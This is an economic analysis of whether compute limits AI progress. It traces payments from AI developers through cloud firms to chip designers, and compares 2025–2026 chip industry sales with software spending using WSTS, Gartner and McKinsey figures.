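# Is compute the binding input to AI progress? The chip industry's size against the software market, and how far ahead either can be projected

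## Compute, chips and software: who pays whom

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company that builds AI models buys compute and combines it with data, algorithms and the work of its researchers to make better models. Whether compute is the *binding* input, the one whose shortage sets the pace, matters for forecasting how fast AI will improve, because analysts can count the supply of compute and, within limits, project it, which nobody can do for good ideas.

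AI developers tend to talk as if compute were the binding input to AI progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus (Form S-1) in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its ability to build leading models depends on access to enormous and growing quantities of specialized compute. Lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence on its own. Payments between companies are better evidence, but interpreting them requires knowing who pays whom.

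### Chips, and what developers do with them

Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are the GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia, and Google designs its own, the TPU. An accelerator needs logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which hold the data for those calculations. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and package next to the logic chips so that data arrives fast enough to keep them running.

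Memory is the largest component cost in AI accelerators. In *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the high-bandwidth memory in one B200, an Nvidia accelerator, costs about $2,900, that packaging costs $1,100, and that the logic chip accounts for less than 15 percent of the production cost. Epoch AI also finds that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of component spending across the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025.

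Analysts measure compute in arithmetic operations or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

Developers use compute in three ways. *Training* builds a model by processing huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. *Experiments* test research ideas, often at small scale, before developers commit to a large training run. *Inference* runs the finished model each time a user makes a request.

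Experiments take a large part of the research budget, though popular accounts often leave them out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of models the company released. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do. The sample is only three companies, and the figures for each have wide error bars.

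Training and experiments contribute to AI progress directly, while inference contributes mainly through the revenue it brings in. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, and by 2025 inference used roughly half of the company's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leans further towards research. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

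### Following $100 down the chain

Suppose a business pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude. About $48 of that goes to compute, based on Forlini's account that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 against $11.6 billion of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large data centers and sell time on them.

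The cloud company has to fill those data centers. GPUs and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. If the $48 covers some $38 of data-center cost and leaves the rest as margin, then about $30 goes to a server maker, which assembles accelerators and other parts into working machines. Say that the server maker passes $24 of this to a chip designer. (Both of these margins are assumptions, chosen to show the mechanism.)

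A chip designer such as Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so roughly a quarter of its revenue went on the direct cost of its products. At that rate, Nvidia passes on about $6 of the $24 to its suppliers. Some of it goes to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others, and some to a memory maker. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC packages the B200. If the $6 divides as the B200's costs do, the memory maker gets about $2.70, the foundry gets at most $1.90, and makers of smaller parts share the rest.

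| Firm | Receives | Passes down the chain | Keeps, or spends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $100 | $48 | $52 |
| Cloud company | $48 | $30 | $18 |
| Server maker | $30 | $24 | $6 |
| Chip designer | $24 | $6 | $18 |
| Foundry, memory maker, other parts makers | $6 | – | $6 |
| Total | $208 | | $100 |

Real payments are messier, mainly because they come at different times. A cloud company buys an accelerator once and rents it out for years. The purchase is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, and the chip designer books the whole sale long before the cloud company has earned the money back. During a building boom, chip revenue therefore far exceeds what AI users are paying. Commitments to future spending are larger still. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's filing and reports that the company cannot cancel 70 percent of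 them. Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Some chains also have fewer links. Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself and put them in data centers that other firms operate. When Google runs its models on its own TPUs, no accelerator is sold. Sales statistics can miss such captive chips, which a company designs for its own use.

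In other places money flows both ways along the chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, buy its models and have invested in it, so part of what Anthropic pays them may be money they put in.

Frontier developers, those with the most advanced models, account for only part of the demand for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Accelerator sales therefore reflect much more than the competition to build the best model.

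### Revenue and value added

In the table, one customer paid $100, but the firms in the chain recorded $208 of revenue in total. Each firm correctly reported what its own customers paid it, so the same dollars appear in several firms' revenue. Economists avoid this double counting by using value added, a firm's revenue minus what it pays its suppliers. Value added along a complete chain sums to what the final customer paid.

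Nvidia is a good case because it keeps so much of its revenue. It made about $87 billion in gross profit on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 74.8 percent. Gross profit roughly approximates value added, since a company's direct costs include some of its own wages and its other expenses include purchases from other companies. But value added cannot be lower than operating income, which is calculated after wages and was $77.5 billion, so Nvidia's own value added is at least two-thirds of its revenue.

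The AI developers look very different. Anthropic's value added in the second quarter of 2026 was at most $6 billion on $11.6 billion of revenue, a figure that subtracts payments to compute suppliers but not to others. OpenAI's was negative in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to press reports relayed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors covered the difference, so some of the chip companies' revenue is not yet covered by what AI customers pay.

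Bookkeeping choices add to the confusion. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. American accounting rules also permit leaving the cut out of revenue. The choice matters because such sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

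Memory involves a similar choice. Most analysts credit the profit on HBM to the memory maker, while McKinsey's *Hiding in plain sight* credits the value of the whole package, including memory, to the chip designer. Either method is defensible, but adding a designer's sales to a memory maker's sales counts the same memory twice.

Chip and software sales overlap because chips are partly an input to software. When an accounting program adds an AI assistant, its publisher pays a developer or a cloud company for the model and recovers the cost through the subscription price. Statisticians record the subscription as software spending, but part of it ends up as revenue for Nvidia and the memory makers. Adding the two industries' sales together therefore counts some of the money twice. The two totals can still be compared, though a dollar of sales means something different in each.

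### What makes an input binding

An input is binding if its shortage sets the pace, so that a given percentage increase in it speeds progress more than the same percentage increase in any other input would. The comparison uses percentages because one extra researcher and one extra chip are not comparable. If 10 percent more compute raised the rate of progress by 6 percent, and 10 percent more researchers raised it by 3 percent, compute would be the binding input, although researchers would still matter.

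The binding input can also change. Suppose each researcher at a laboratory can use exactly 1,000 chips. If the laboratory has 100 researchers and 80,000 chips, chips are the binding input, and hiring more researchers would not help. Above 100,000 chips, researchers become the binding input, and additional chips sit idle. Three tests help identify which input is binding for a company.

**Share of cost.** A company that spends its money well will spend until the last dollar on each input buys the same amount of progress. Write *C* for the quantity of compute, *L* for the quantity of researchers' labor, *p* for the price of each, and *ε* for the percentage gain in progress from 1 percent more of each. Then

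ε_C / ε_L = (p_C × C) / (p_L × L)

On this reasoning, if a developer spends three dollars on compute for each dollar on researchers, 1 percent more compute helps it three times as much as 1 percent more researchers. The right comparison is between R&D compute and the pay of the researchers who use it. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. The figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because part of the expense went on serving customers.

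The test also assumes that the company can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. If suppliers ration it, the company spends less than it would like, and the cost share understates how much compute matters. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers could put their own compute needs first.

Buyers who cannot do without a scarce input bid up its price and go on buying. Demand from data centers has more than doubled memory prices in 12 months, according to the market research firm Gartner, as reported in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026). Gartner expects the higher prices to hold back demand from end users, but it keeps raising its forecast for spending on data-center systems, which suggests that data centers need the memory more.

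High chip prices have other causes, though. Epoch AI's cost estimate implies a margin of about 80 percent on a B200, which costs $6,400 to make and sells for around $32,000. Some of that margin comes from scarcity and some from Nvidia's lack of close rivals, but the price alone isn't enough to work out how much comes from each. Even if chips are scarce, they may not be what limits AI progress, because customers' demand for inference could push up chip prices even if researchers had all the compute they could use.

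The most direct test of whether compute is the binding input is to add compute, hold everything else fixed, and see how much faster progress goes. It is also the hardest test to carry out, because developers never hold everything else fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, but its staff and algorithms also changed, so its better models cannot be attributed to compute alone. Progress can also look different depending on whether it is measured by a model's test scores, its usefulness or the company's revenue.

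### Why set chips beside software

The size of the chip industry limits how many AI chips the world can make without new factories. AI chips are made in the same kinds of factory as the chips in phones, cars and laptops. If AI chips use a fifth of some existing capacity, giving them the rest could multiply their output by five at most, and would leave none for other products. Epoch AI estimates AI chips' share of silicon wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each chip needs all three, so the one with the least slack limits output.

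Sales figures are an imperfect guide to that ceiling because they depend on price as well as quantity. If memory prices double, the chip industry's revenue rises even if it makes no more chips.

Someone eventually has to pay for the chips, and software is a natural first market for AI because companies already have budgets for it and programmers took to AI early. Gartner expects the world to spend about $1.46 trillion on software in 2026. Lorica warns against reading too much into programmers' enthusiasm. When code gets cheaper, companies may write more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster has no reason to want more claims.

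The software market is not a firm upper limit either. Anthropic points investors to the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year, which is far more than anyone spends on software. Lorica replies that the value of that work is different from the revenue open to a company selling models. How much of that value AI developers can turn into revenue will determine how long customers, rather than investors, can pay for more chips.

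## How the chip industry's size is measured

Most of the chip industry totals that newspapers and analysts quote come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organization of chip companies. WSTS puts worldwide chip sales at $795.6 billion for 2025 and expects $1.80 trillion for 2026. Other firms count differently, and the consulting firm McKinsey argues that the usual totals for 2024 left out as much as a fifth of the industry's value.

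### How WSTS builds its total

WSTS has 49 member companies, which pay for it through fees and supervise its work. Its own staff consists of two people, according to WSTS's *Organization*. To report, a company has to ship semiconductor products that earn revenue in at least one of the categories that WSTS recognizes. WSTS's *Information Management* describes how the members' figures become a world total:

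1. Each member sends its revenue to a data collection agent, an outside firm that works to the standards of certified public accountants.
2. The agents add up the members' revenue within each region. There are four: the Americas, Europe, Japan and Asia Pacific.
3. A worldwide agent combines the regions.
4. The worldwide agent then adds estimates for companies that do not take part, following instructions from WSTS.

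WSTS never receives an individual company's revenue. Rivals would probably not share their figures if it did. In return, each member that reports on time receives consolidated results for more than 150 products, according to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. But the published total combines reported and estimated revenue, and outsiders can't separate the two.

The count covers revenue from chips that companies have shipped. It excludes signed orders that haven't shipped yet and captive chips, which companies produce for their own use.

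WSTS adds estimates wherever its members account for less than 100 percent of a market segment. These estimates matter most for large chip designers, because misjudging one of them could move the total by tens of billions of dollars. Estimators can start from a listed designer's published revenue, but they need to correct it. Nvidia, for example, reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, which covers parts of two calendar quarters. Adding the full amount to a chip total would also count too much, because it includes sales of networking equipment and complete systems, and the price of Nvidia's accelerators includes memory bought from another company.

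Foundry revenue is excluded from the total, even though foundries are among the biggest companies in the industry, because the price a designer charges for a chip already covers what it paid the foundry. Including both would count the same chip twice. The reporting condition also excludes foundries that only manufacture other companies' designs, since they have no chip products of their own to report.

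Industry estimates can still include payments to foundries. When a phone maker designs a chip for its own phones, nobody sells the finished chip, so most analysts value it at what the phone maker paid to have it made, according to McKinsey.

### Three totals for 2025

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, first announced global semiconductor sales of $791.7 billion for 2025, up 25.6 percent from $630.5 billion in 2024 (I-Connect007, *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*). In June 2026, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* put the 2025 total at $795.6 billion.

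The two figures are versions of the same count. SIA gets its sales data from WSTS, as SIA's *market data* explains, and by July SIA was also giving $795.6 billion for 2025, according to TechNews' *全球半導體今年銷售估 1.5 兆美元創新高，AI 部署驅動* (2026). The $3.9 billion gap, about half a percent, is therefore most likely an ordinary revision. Members may have corrected their reports, or WSTS may have improved its estimates for non-members once those companies published annual accounts.

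Each of SIA's monthly figures is an average over three months, so a sudden jump or fall in sales takes three months to show up in full. For example, the $78.9 billion that SIA gave for December 2025 is one-third of the fourth quarter's $236.6 billion.

Gartner makes its own count. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) put 2025 sales at $809.0 billion, which is 1.7 percent above WSTS. The totals agree better than their parts do:

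| 2025 sales, $ billion | Memory | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, first announcement | – | – | 791.7 |
| WSTS, June 2026 | 230.0 | 565.6 | 795.6 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | 220.1 | 589.0 | 809.0 |

Gartner's total includes about $10 billion less for memory than WSTS's and $23 billion more for everything else. Gartner may be crediting some high-bandwidth memory to the companies that design accelerators, but the difference could also come from different product categories or different estimates for companies that disclose little.

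The research firm TechInsights' count is higher still. Its *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) forecast growth of 26 percent in 2026, to $1,046.8 billion, which implies about $831 billion for 2025. The 2025 total therefore varies by about 5 percent depending on whose count is used, a modest uncertainty for an industry that grew 26 percent that year.

### Memory and the 2026 estimate

WSTS also forecasts sales, and says market researchers from its member companies meet every May and November to share what they know. In the forecast it published on December 1, 2026, after the November meeting, WSTS expects sales of $1.803 trillion for 2026, up from the $1.51 trillion it expected in June. 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the forecast, puts the main segments at $1.02 trillion for memory, up 344.8 percent, and $464.5 billion for logic chips, up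 55 percent.

| WSTS sales, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 165.5 | 230.0 | 1,023 |
| Logic | 215.8 | 299.5 | 464.5 |
| All other chips | 249.2 | 266.1 | about 315 |
| Total | 630.5 | 795.6 | 1,803 |

Chip sales doubled in 2026, and memory accounts for nearly four-fifths of the added dollars, largely because memory prices rose. Memory's share of all chip sales went from 29 percent to 57 percent in one year. Excluding memory, the industry still grew by 38 percent, which would have been an excellent year by past standards.

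"All other chips" covers microprocessors, analog chips, sensors, light-emitting parts and simple components such as single transistors. Their sales rose about 7 percent in 2025. Many go into cars, factories and household goods, and AI has raised demand for them much less.

The $1.803 trillion estimate for 2026 was published with a month of the year left, and about two-thirds of it is sales already reported. Companies sold $702 billion of chips in the first half, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). They sold another $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24.1 percent more than in the second, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). Fourth-quarter sales have to be about $583 billion, 13 percent more than in the third quarter, to reach the estimate. In 2025, sales rose 13.6 percent from the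 third quarter to the fourth. If they don't rise at all this time, the 2026 total will be about $1.74 trillion.

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (December 2025) estimated the 2025 market at $772 billion, and the outcome was 3 percent higher.

These totals include chips sold for every use, not only AI. In August Gartner expected AI data centers to account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026, or about $570 billion of its $1,555 billion forecast. The rest comes from phones, computers, cars and all other products that contain chips. Buyers of those products also pay the higher memory prices, so part of the jump in chip revenue comes from them.

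### McKinsey's recount

WSTS counts sales, and McKinsey's complaint is that more and more valuable chips never pass through a sale. Its recount puts the industry at $775 billion in 2024, against the usual $630 billion to $680 billion. McKinsey builds its figure from four groups of companies:

| Group | Value in 2024, $ billion | In the usual totals already? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip companies based outside China | 604 | Yes, but with packaged accelerators at a lower value |
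| Companies based in China | 93 | Partly |
| Phone makers and others that design chips for their own products | 52 | At manufacturing cost only |
| Designers of captive chips | 25 | No |

WSTS's total must already include at least $27 billion from the lower three rows, so adding those rows to it would count some chips twice. The sum would be about $800 billion, more than McKinsey's own figure. The $27 billion is the gap between WSTS's total of $630.5 billion and McKinsey's $604 billion for companies outside China. It is a minimum because McKinsey values accelerators more generously.

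The case for adding captive chips is the strongest of the four. A data center operator that designs an accelerator for its own use takes up factory capacity and gains compute just as it would by buying from Nvidia, but the accelerator doesn't appear in chip sales. McKinsey values these chips by what the operator spends to design and make them, including research and overheads. Even this addition can double count some spending, because the operator's payments to a memory maker for HBM, or to another chip company for help designing and delivering the chip, are ordinary sales that may already be in the total.

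McKinsey's $25 billion is more likely too low than too high as a measure of the compute involved, because it excludes profit, while Nvidia's prices include it. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so it charges roughly four times its direct costs. Two accelerators of equal power and manufacturing cost can therefore enter the total at very different values, depending on whether they were sold or made for the designer's own use. McKinsey also lists captive designers among the fastest-growing companies, so a 2024 figure is a poor guide to 2026.

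McKinsey treats phone makers differently, starting from what the phone maker spends on the chip and adding the profit that an outside supplier would typically have earned. If the chip costs the phone maker $40 and a supplier would have earned a 50 percent gross margin, McKinsey records $80 instead of the $40 recorded by the usual method.

This makes sense for comparing companies, since a rival phone maker that buys a similar chip for $80 adds $80 to the statistics. National statisticians do something similar when they count the rent homeowners would have paid as tenants. But nobody pays the additional $40, which is part of the phone maker's profit on the phone. Chip sales and software sales are both sums of actual payments, so including an imagined payment for chips would bias the comparison.

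Packaged accelerators are harder, because McKinsey credits the memory inside them to the chip designer and most analysts leave it to the memory maker. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's B200 make it possible to work through the difference. The price of around $32,000 is five times the production cost of $6,400, which includes $2,900 of HBM. Spread that markup evenly over the parts, and the memory accounts for $14,500 of the price and everything else for $17,500. There are then three possible totals:

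- **The usual method** adds $17,500 for the designer and $2,900 for the memory maker, or $20,400. Nvidia's markup on the memory, $11,600, disappears, although the customer paid it.
- **The full price, counted once,** is $32,000.
- **The full price plus the memory maker's sale** is $34,900, which counts the memory twice.

McKinsey is right that a count should include everything the customer paid. But its article describes adding the value of high-bandwidth memory to chip designers' sales without describing a matching deduction from memory makers' sales. If McKinsey made no deduction, it counted the memory twice, and its total is too high by the amount designers spent on that memory.

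Two comparisons suggest that the way accelerators are counted makes a real difference. First, McKinsey values all memory in 2024 at $220 billion, a third more than WSTS's $165.5 billion. Chinese memory makers may explain some of that gap, and so may the designers' markup on HBM. Second, a quarter of WSTS's 2026 estimate for logic chips is $116 billion, almost exactly what Nvidia alone reported for its latest quarter, yet the segment also includes logic chips from AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm and many smaller firms. Logic sales were probably above their yearly average by then, but not by enough to cover the other firms' sales, so WSTS must be counting a good deal less than Nvidia's full revenue. It is right to exclude some of that revenue, because cables and cabinets aren't chips. The rest of the difference may be markup on memory that WSTS doesn't count.

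McKinsey also counts all the profit on Nvidia's chips. The usual estimates subtract part of it to allow for the programs Nvidia supplies, often at no charge, to make the chips easier to use. Counting all of it seems fair as long as nobody also counts the programs in the software market. That risk looks small, since customers don't pay for them separately.

The $93 billion for companies based in China is the hardest part of the estimate for outsiders to check. McKinsey combines the revenue that companies report, revenue it infers from the size of their factories, and data from its own private models. It also allows for factories that now run well below capacity. An estimate is worth attempting because China accounts for about half of the factory capacity that the industry plans to add between 2024 and 2028, and many Chinese companies publish little. But inferring revenue from factories can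 bring foundries back into the count. If McKinsey adds a Chinese foundry's output to the sales of the designer it makes chips for, it counts the same chips twice. The article does not explain how McKinsey separates foundry output from designers' sales.

McKinsey's total is about $145 billion higher than WSTS's. Captive chips account for at most $25 billion of the difference. If phone makers' chips carry a typical margin of 50 percent, the added profit on them accounts for another $26 billion. The remaining amount, more than $90 billion and almost two-thirds of the difference, must come from Chinese companies and the higher value of packaged accelerators, where double counting is a bigger concern. A cautious estimate for 2024 would add the captive chips to WSTS's total, giving about $655 billion, and beyond that would add only the accelerator markup that WSTS leaves out.

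## How the software market is measured, and which industry is larger

Software is harder to size than chips because companies write a great deal of software they never sell. This comparison uses Gartner's estimate, which counts only what customers pay for. In its October 2026 forecast, which Gibson reproduces, Gartner expects the world to spend $1,464 billion on software in 2026, 15.2 percent more than in 2025, and $1,679 billion in 2027, a further increase of 14.6 percent. The 2026 growth rate implies about $1,271 billion for 2025, the same figure Gartner (2026) gave in July.

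### What Gartner counts as software

Gartner analyzes the sales of more than 1,000 vendors and sorts the revenue by what the customer bought. Its software category covers applications, such as accounting and payroll programs, and the infrastructure software underneath them, mainly databases, security and networking. Gartner's *Sector Overview* (2026) puts infrastructure software at $442 billion in 2024, about 40 percent of all software spending that year. Spending on generative AI models also counts as software, and Gartner (2026) expects its share of the market to rise.

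Gartner counts two related categories separately from software. *Infrastructure as a service* (IaaS) means renting raw computing power from a cloud company, and Gartner expects customers to spend $292 billion on it in 2026. *Services*, at $1,557 billion, covers the work of installing, adapting and running systems for clients. Gartner used to report the two together. Campus Technology's *Gartner Estimates Worldwide IT Spending at $6.31T for 2026* (2026) lists IaaS among IT services, next to application implementation and managed services. Services and IaaS add up to $1,714 billion for 2025 in the July table, close to the $1,719 billion that Gartner (2025) published for the combined category the previous October, so the split took nothing out of software, and older and newer software totals are comparable.

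Gartner's software estimate has also changed little. Its October 2025 forecast for 2026 was $1,433 billion, 2 percent below its current one. Over roughly the same period, WSTS nearly doubled its forecast of 2026 chip sales, so most of the uncertainty in any chip-to-software ratio comes from the chip figure.

### Chips overtook software in 2026

The table uses Gartner's software spending and WSTS's chip sales, including the December estimate for 2026.

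| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Software spending | 1,271 | 1,464 |
| Chip sales | 796 | 1,803 |
| Memory | 230 | 1,023 |
| Chip sales without memory | 566 | 780 |
| Chips ÷ software | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| Chips without memory ÷ software | 0.45 | 0.53 |

For every dollar customers spend on software, chip companies sold 63 cents' worth of chips in 2025 and are forecast to sell $1.23 worth in 2026. Chips overtake software in 2026 only because of memory. Without it, the figure rises from 45 cents to 53 cents, and at that pace chips would need several more years to catch up. Software would still be ahead if memory sales reached only $684 billion, which is a third less than WSTS expects but almost three times the 2025 figure.

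Quarterly figures suggest that chip sales overtook software spending in the second quarter of 2026. Chip companies sold about $285 billion in the first quarter and $417 billion in the second, a figure derived from the third-quarter growth rate that Chen reports. Software spending averages $366 billion a quarter. Chip sales for the year to date passed software spending over the summer. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) puts cumulative chip sales above $1 trillion by August, when eight months of software spending at an even pace would have come to $976 billion. Fourth-quarter chip sales would have to fall by more than half for software to finish the year ahead.

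Gartner also forecasts chip sales, so both sides of the ratio can come from one firm. Its August forecast of $1,555 billion gives a chip-to-software ratio of 1.06, or 0.49 without memory, which confirms that chips are the larger industry only if memory is included. But the forecast looks out of date. Companies had already sold about $1,220 billion of chips by the end of September, so sales would have to fall from $518 billion in the third quarter to about $335 billion in the fourth to match it.

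WSTS's total for 2026 is also suspiciously large beside Gartner's figures for hardware. Gartner expects buyers to spend $879 billion on data-center systems and $847 billion on devices such as phones and computers, or $1,726 billion in all. That is less than WSTS's total for chips alone, although the price of a phone or a server has to cover much more than its chips. In 2025 chip sales were equal to 61 percent of spending in the two hardware categories. Cars, factories and household goods also use chips, but not enough to explain such a jump.

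Timing probably explains part of it. A chip can enter the sales figures months before the finished server reaches its buyer. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027, and some of the chips for the 2027 servers must already be in the 2026 sales figures. Buyers who fear a shortage may also be stockpiling chips, and Gartner could be missing some of the servers that cloud companies design for themselves. If timing and stockpiling are the main causes, part of the chip industry's lead over software comes from sales pulled forward from 2027.

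### Software that Gartner leaves out

The chip industry is $339 billion larger than the software market in 2026, but Gartner's definition of software leaves out several things that could easily exceed that difference.

The biggest omission is probably software that companies write for themselves. If a bank employs a thousand programmers to maintain its payment system, Gartner's figure includes only spending on the tools they use. At $100,000 a year each, 3.4 million programmers working on their own employers' systems would cost as much as the whole gap, and that is a modest fraction of the world's tens of millions of programmers.

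National statisticians count some software that Gartner leaves out. Under the international rules for measuring GDP, software counts as investment whether a company buys it, commissions it or writes it with its own staff. Statisticians value in-house programs mainly at what they cost to produce, which is mostly programmers' pay. But the rules treat a monthly subscription as a purchase of services, because the customer never acquires an asset. Software investment in the national accounts therefore overlaps with Gartner's total without containing it. Dividing chip sales by software investment would give a ratio with a different meaning from one based on Gartner's total.

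Custom programming raises a similar problem because Gartner counts some of it as services. If it makes up 22 percent of services spending, adding that share to software would by itself erase the chip industry's lead. Adding all services spending would overstate the software market, because much of it pays for support and for running equipment.

The case for adding IaaS is weaker. Including it would lower the 2026 ratio to 1.03, close to parity, but a company that rents a server is paying for hardware. The rent covers the cost of the chips inside, so counting it as software would put chip spending on both sides of the comparison.

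Google's search engine and Meta's social networks, among the most heavily used software in the world, are free to users and paid for by advertisers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta together reported more than $400 billion of advertising revenue for 2024, which is also more than the gap. It is debatable whether this counts as software revenue, because advertisers are buying people's attention and would buy it from a television channel too. The revenue still matters for AI, because both companies use large numbers of accelerators to run these services.

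A fair comparison would also add captive chips to the chip industry's total. That would widen its lead, but McKinsey valued such chips at only $25 billion in 2024, and even ten times as much would not offset all the missing software. So the chip industry has overtaken the market for software that companies sell, but very likely not software as a whole, if that includes what companies write for their own use.

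More software may soon fall outside Gartner's count. *What Gartner's 2027 software forecast means for buyers* (Owen, 2026) relays the view of SaaStr, a website about the software business, that employees can now build a small departmental tool in an afternoon with an AI platform. Companies that do this cancel a subscription and pay the platform for usage instead, and Gartner doesn't count the software they write. Its total could then grow more slowly than the amount of software in use.

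### Where AI revenue appears

A customer's payment to an AI developer counts as software sales, while the chips that run the model count as semiconductor sales. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, about $24 of every $100 that a business pays Anthropic eventually reaches a chip designer. If software revenue paid for all chips in this way, chip sales would be about a quarter of software sales. Chip sales have overtaken software sales because AI companies buy chips ahead of revenue and because most chips have nothing to do with AI.

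On Gartner's forecasts, spending on chips for AI data centers in 2026 will be about 20 times spending on generative AI models. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) reproduces a Gartner table that puts spending on models at $28 billion in 2026 and $51 billion in 2027. Gartner's August forecast puts 2026 spending on the chips at about $570 billion.

That comparison exaggerates the mismatch, partly because the models line looks too small. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If its quarterly revenue stays at the second quarter's $11.6 billion, its total for the year will be about $39 billion, well over what Gartner expects all model developers to receive. Gartner probably counts some of this money elsewhere. Its November table has a separate $30 billion line for AI agents and assistants, which was not in the May version (Gartner, 2026). Gartner also measures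 spending by end users, so the fees that software publishers pay for models may appear only under the publishers' own products. Either way, the money still counts as software spending. Even if Gartner had missed $50 billion of model revenue, the chip-to-software ratio would fall only from 1.23 to 1.19.

Gartner's AI software figure, by contrast, is probably too large to measure what AI earns. The November table puts it at $458 billion for 2026, almost a third of all software spending. In the May table it grew by $170 billion in a year, from $283 billion to $453 billion, while total software spending grew by about $193 billion. If that total includes all AI software, spending on other software grew by only about 2 percent. It is more likely that some existing software was relabeled as AI than that ordinary software suddenly almost stopped growing. In October 2025, John-David Lovelock, the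 Gartner analyst who leads these forecasts, described generative AI features as ubiquitous in software that companies already own. When a publisher adds an assistant to an existing program, Gartner may count the program's full price as AI spending, even though most customers would have bought the program anyway.

What companies pay is better evidence of a shift. *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*, in The Information, reports that AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor accounted for 8 percent of spending by customers of Zip, which sells purchasing software. Gartner's models line is about 2 percent of software spending. Zip's customers are probably quicker than most companies to adopt AI, so their 8 percent probably overstates the worldwide share. But the newsletter also reports that companies are moving money to these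 providers from traditional software. This doesn't change Gartner's total, which includes both kinds of seller, but it sends more money to chip companies, because Anthropic spends nearly half its revenue on compute and a conventional software publisher probably spends far less.

### How much of the growth is price

Spending can rise because customers buy more or because they pay more for the same thing. Lovelock said in October 2025 that new generative AI features were raising the cost of software. Gartner (2025) reported price increases across all software categories in Europe. According to Owen, SaaStr attributes a meaningful share of software's growth in 2027 to higher prices for the same users, along with AI add-ons and usage-based charges. SaaStr gives no number, and Owen notes that its summary of the Gartner forecast does not separate price from volume.

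An earlier SaaStr article reported that chief information officers were setting aside 9 percent of their IT budgets for price increases on existing services. Most of that money must cover things other than software, although SaaStr presents it as money for software the companies already have. Software is about 23 percent of the IT spending Gartner counts. If price increases took up 9 of those 23 points, the same software would have cost only 14 points before, so its price would have risen by almost two-thirds in a year. Software's share of company budgets is higher, because Gartner's total includes consumers' phones, but even at 40 percent the implied increase would be 29 percent.

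If we instead treat it as a price rise of about 9 percent on everything, including software, then the quantity of software sold grew by nearly 6 percent in 2026, and higher prices accounted for about three-fifths of the market's growth. This is a reasonable guess at best. As Owen notes, some of the price increase also pays for new features, which customers may or may not have wanted.

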